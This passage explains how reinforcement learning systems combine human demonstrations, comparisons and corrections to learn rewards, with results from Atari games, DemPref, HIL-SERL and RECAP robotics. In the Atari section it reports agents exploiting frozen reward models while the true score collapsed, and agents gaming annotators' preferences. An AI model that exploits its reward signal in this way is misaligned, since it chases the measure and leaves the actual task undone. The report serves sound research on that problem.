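At β = 1, someone who dislikes every step goes straight to the goal with probability 0.67, and someone who dislikes only cell 1 does so with probability 0.42. A demonstration of the direct route therefore raises the probability of the per-step reward from 50% to 61%. If the person then prefers the direct route to the detour, that probability rises to 74%. Asking them to compare the direct route with the wasted step in cell 1 wouldn't help, because both rewards predict the same answer.

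The order of the signals doesn't affect the product, but an algorithm can choose better questions once it has a demonstration. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes demonstrations as informative but imprecise, and comparisons as fine-grained. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) includes a theorem that the most efficient order is demonstrations first, then comparisons chosen by the algorithm.

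### Nine Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues used the signals in sequence:

1. The agent imitates recorded games played by an expert game tester.
2. An annotator compares 1.7-second clips of the agent's play, and a reward model learns from the answers.
3. The agent practises by deep Q-learning on the predicted reward. The demonstrations stay in its memory, and an extra term in the loss keeps the values of the expert's actions above those of other actions.
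4. Comparisons continue during practice, up to a total of 6,800.

In some runs, the researchers also generated comparisons automatically by assuming that any demonstration clip was better than a clip of the agent's early play. A program with access to the game's score made most of the other comparisons.

| Game | Demonstrator's average score | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
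| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |

(Both kinds of agent had the full 6,800 comparisons. The last column also includes the automatic ones.)

Demonstrations made a large difference in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye, Q\*bert and Hero. Without them, agents in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye made no progress, probably because their clips showed almost no behavior worth preferring. In Q\*bert, demonstrations plus about 1,100 comparisons produced better results than 6,800 comparisons alone. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

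Adding comparisons worked better than imitation alone in at least seven of the nine games. The clear exception was Private Eye, where adding comparisons made the agent much worse unless the researchers included the automatic ones.

Demonstrations hurt performance in the racing game Enduro because the demonstrator played rather badly and the imitation term kept pulling the agent back towards that level. Phasing the term out during training helped in Enduro but hurt in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

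The researchers also froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents learned to exploit the reward model, so the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed. Persistent exploitation appeared only with frozen models, which supports Christiano and colleagues' practice of collecting comparisons throughout training.

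Human annotators did about as well as the program in most games but clearly worse in three. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball past to get an easy hit after the restart.

### DemPref: comparisons that start from a demonstration

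Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced DemPref, which uses a single likelihood. The reward is a weighted sum of features, w · Φ, and the algorithm starts with all weight vectors of length at most 1 equally likely. After a demonstration ξ, the probability of each w is proportional to

exp(β_D · w · Φ(ξ))

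The algorithm then picks the pair of trajectories whose comparison should rule out the most remaining weights, and uses the person's answer to update the probabilities. Comparisons have their own rationality parameter, β_R, because someone may judge a robot's movements more reliably than they can steer it.

The formula for demonstrations leaves out the noisy-choice formula's sum over everything else the person could have done. It therefore favours weights that give the demonstration a high reward, even if other behaviour would earn more.

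In simulation, one demonstration and 10 comparisons gave as accurate a reward as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 in a reaching task for a robot arm. In the reaching task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, three demonstrations were worse than one because they made the algorithm more confident in the wrong region, which then had to be corrected with comparisons.

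In one refinement, the person ranks the demonstration against two new trajectories, and the highest-ranked of the three becomes an option in the next question. This helped most when the demonstration was poor.

Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person used both DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 comparisons, and Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, with five demonstrations. They judged DemPref's robot significantly better at the task and preferred DemPref for future use, but didn't find it easier, partly because each question took about 45 seconds to generate. Many of the robots trained on demonstrations alone never reached for the goal. Their learned rewards put so much weight on avoiding the obstacle that when it stood closer in the test, staying away earned a higher reward than approaching the goal. The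 simplified formula may be one reason, although Palan and colleagues blame the lack of variety in the training setup.

### HIL-SERL: corrections tested by their results

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms on real hardware with a system called HIL-SERL:

1. An operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trained on them supplies the reward, which is positive when the task is complete and 0 otherwise.
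2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration memory.
3. The robot practises, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or heads for trouble. Corrections go into both the demonstration memory and a practice memory. The robot's own steps go only into the practice memory.
4. An off-policy algorithm trains a Q-function and a policy on equal amounts of data from the two memories.
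5. As the policy improves, the operator steps in less often and for shorter periods.

Proxy value propagation gives an action a high value because a person chose it, whereas HIL-SERL does so only if the action leads to success. The robot can therefore learn from a clumsy correction without having to copy it, and discounting favours finishing sooner. But if the operator often takes over for long stretches and finishes the task, the Q-function overestimates how well the robot is doing, which can make training unstable.

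For most tasks, the researchers compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, an imitation method that also learns from human takeovers, and gave both methods the same number of episodes and a similar number of corrections.

| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per run, imitation | Seconds per run, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
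| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Passing an object between arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test runs on each of 12 tasks, while the imitation policies averaged a 49.7% success rate. A policy with no failures in 100 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

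Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks used to test this. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded 48% of the time on the memory card task, never on the dashboard task, and every time when flipping an object in a pan. Corrections thus seem to matter most when the robot has to keep adjusting its movements to what it sees. For one task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, the researchers used 30 demonstrations and no corrections, because correcting such a fast movement would be impractical.

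### RECAP: labelling actions as better or worse than usual

HIL-SERL trains a separate policy from a few demonstrations for each task. RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, improves a large vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, started with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and fine-tuned it on demonstrations of the target task. They then repeated these steps once or more:

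1. The robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A value function learns to predict the number of steps left until success. The reward is −1 per step, as in the corridor, with a large penalty for failing.
3. The value function estimates the advantage of each action from what happened over the next 50 steps: the rewards collected, plus the value at the end, minus the value at the start.
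4. Actions whose advantage passes a threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". Typically about 40% of the robot's own data is positive. Corrections are always positive.
5. The policy trains on all the data by supervised learning, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, the label is set to positive.

The coin-flipping agent in the corridor takes half its steps backward, so cloning them would produce an agent that does the same. If each step is instead labelled by the sign of its advantage, every forward step is positive and every backward step is negative. A policy trained with these labels learns both kinds of step, and it always goes forward when the label is set to positive. This avoids policy-gradient training, which is difficult here because the probability of a movement is hard to calculate with this model.

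The tasks included making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes in a factory. The espresso data came from 414 autonomous attempts and 429 with corrections. Training on the robot's experience more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry. In one demonstration, the robot made espresso for 13 hours.

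A robot can improve through practice without corrections. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 autonomous attempts raised successes per hour by 50%. By then the robot was nearly as fast as the experts, who found it hard to give useful corrections. In a stricter test, where a T-shirt's collar had to face up, success reached 97%. According to the main text, this came from reinforcement learning without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so this result is weaker evidence. No experiment on the espresso and box tasks separates the effect of corrections from that of practice.

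### Fewer corrections, and less trust in them

RECAP labels corrections as positive, which assumes that experts always correct well. Amin and colleagues themselves warn that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. The assumption is even less likely to hold for humanoid robots, whose whole bodies and hands are hard to control remotely. *ROVE* (2026) therefore treats takeovers as data of mixed quality and learns a value function to find the useful parts. On real humanoid tasks, it outperformed other methods that learn from experience.

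Other systems are designed to learn more from each correction or to do without the operator. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts with 20 demonstrations, adds live corrections, and shapes the Q-function around the actions people took. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces human takeovers with automatic ones. On five of six tasks, its method took no longer than HIL-SERL to reach 100% success.

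*WorldSample* (2026) adds experience generated by a world model. It averaged 82% success over five tasks, compared with 56% for HIL-SERL. On the hardest task, WorldSample succeeded 42% of the time and HIL-SERL 10%. HIL-SERL had perfect scores in 2024, but these results show that it doesn't achieve them on every task.

In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), a robot practises mostly alone while a vision-language model judges the results. In a typical six-hour run, people had to restore the scene in 30 of 456 episodes. The average success rate over eight tasks, as judged by people, rose from 55% to 71.9%. Success rates don't show how much people helped, so *BEE* (2026) also measures the share of control steps that a person takes over during training.

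### Six kinds of feedback compared

These systems differ in too many ways for their results to show which type of feedback is most useful. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison of six types in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and highway driving. They used programs to generate 10,000 pieces of feedback of each type and trained a separate reward model on each type. Four of the types were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, corrections, and demonstrations by a trained agent, which the reward model learned to prefer to random behaviour. The other two were descriptions, which scored a group of similar states and actions, and descriptive comparisons, which picked the better of two such groups.

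Agents trained on the two descriptive types of feedback generally performed best, though demonstrations did best in Swimmer. Other types often matched or beat ordinary comparisons. Descriptions also remained effective when the researchers added errors. But each description came from the average true reward of its group, which is close to reading the reward directly. A person would find it much harder to score thousands of combinations of joint positions and movements. A demonstration also takes a person longer than a rating, so equal numbers of answers don't mean equal effort.

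A reward model could be useful without closely matching the true reward. Rewards learned from demonstrations and corrections correlated less with the true reward than the other learned rewards did, yet in the Humanoid environment, agents trained on demonstrations came close to the expert. In the Ant environment, the correlation was high but the agents did poorly.

Averaging the predictions of the reward models for all six feedback types worked as well as the best single type in HalfCheetah, but in Walker2d it at best matched the average single type. Giving more weight to models with less uncertain predictions didn't reliably solve this. In preliminary tests, selected combinations of feedback types did better than all six together.

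### What each extra signal costs

Reward models trained on different signals may use different scales. Ratings have a fixed range, but comparisons don't determine the scale of the reward. If one model's rewards vary by 10 and another's by 0.1, an agent trained on their average will learn almost entirely from the first. Rescaling can fix this, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each signal. Even with one reward model, Ibarz and colleagues had to rescale its output regularly to keep training stable.

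A single likelihood avoids separate reward scales, but the rationality parameters set the weight of each signal. Suppose the person in the corridor dislikes every step but takes the detour by accident while demonstrating. With β = 1 for demonstrations, the probability of the per-step reward falls from 50% to 18%, and three comparisons in favour of the direct route are needed to bring it back above 50%. With β = 0.2, it falls only to 43%, and one comparison is enough. But a low β also reduces how much can be learned from a good demonstration.

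Different kinds of feedback can conflict even when nobody makes a mistake. Palan and colleagues cite a finding that people don't want autonomous cars to drive as aggressively as they themselves do. These people's demonstrations would then imply a different reward from their comparisons, and a formula that assumes a single reward would produce a compromise that may match neither.

Each channel also needs its own assumption about the person:

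| System | Assumption about demonstrations or corrections | Assumption about the other signal |
|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues | The expert's actions are better than the alternatives | Annotators compare summed reward, with some random errors |
| DemPref | Demonstrations are noisily good, with reliability β_D | Comparisons are noisily right, with reliability β_R |
| HIL-SERL | Human actions help the robot find success | The operator's examples show what success looks like |
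| RECAP | Corrections are always good | People label success and failure correctly |

A success signal can limit the damage from bad demonstrations or corrections, as it does in HIL-SERL, but then any error in that signal affects everything the robot learns. If the classifier that produces the signal accepts a partly inserted memory card, training will reinforce partial insertion.
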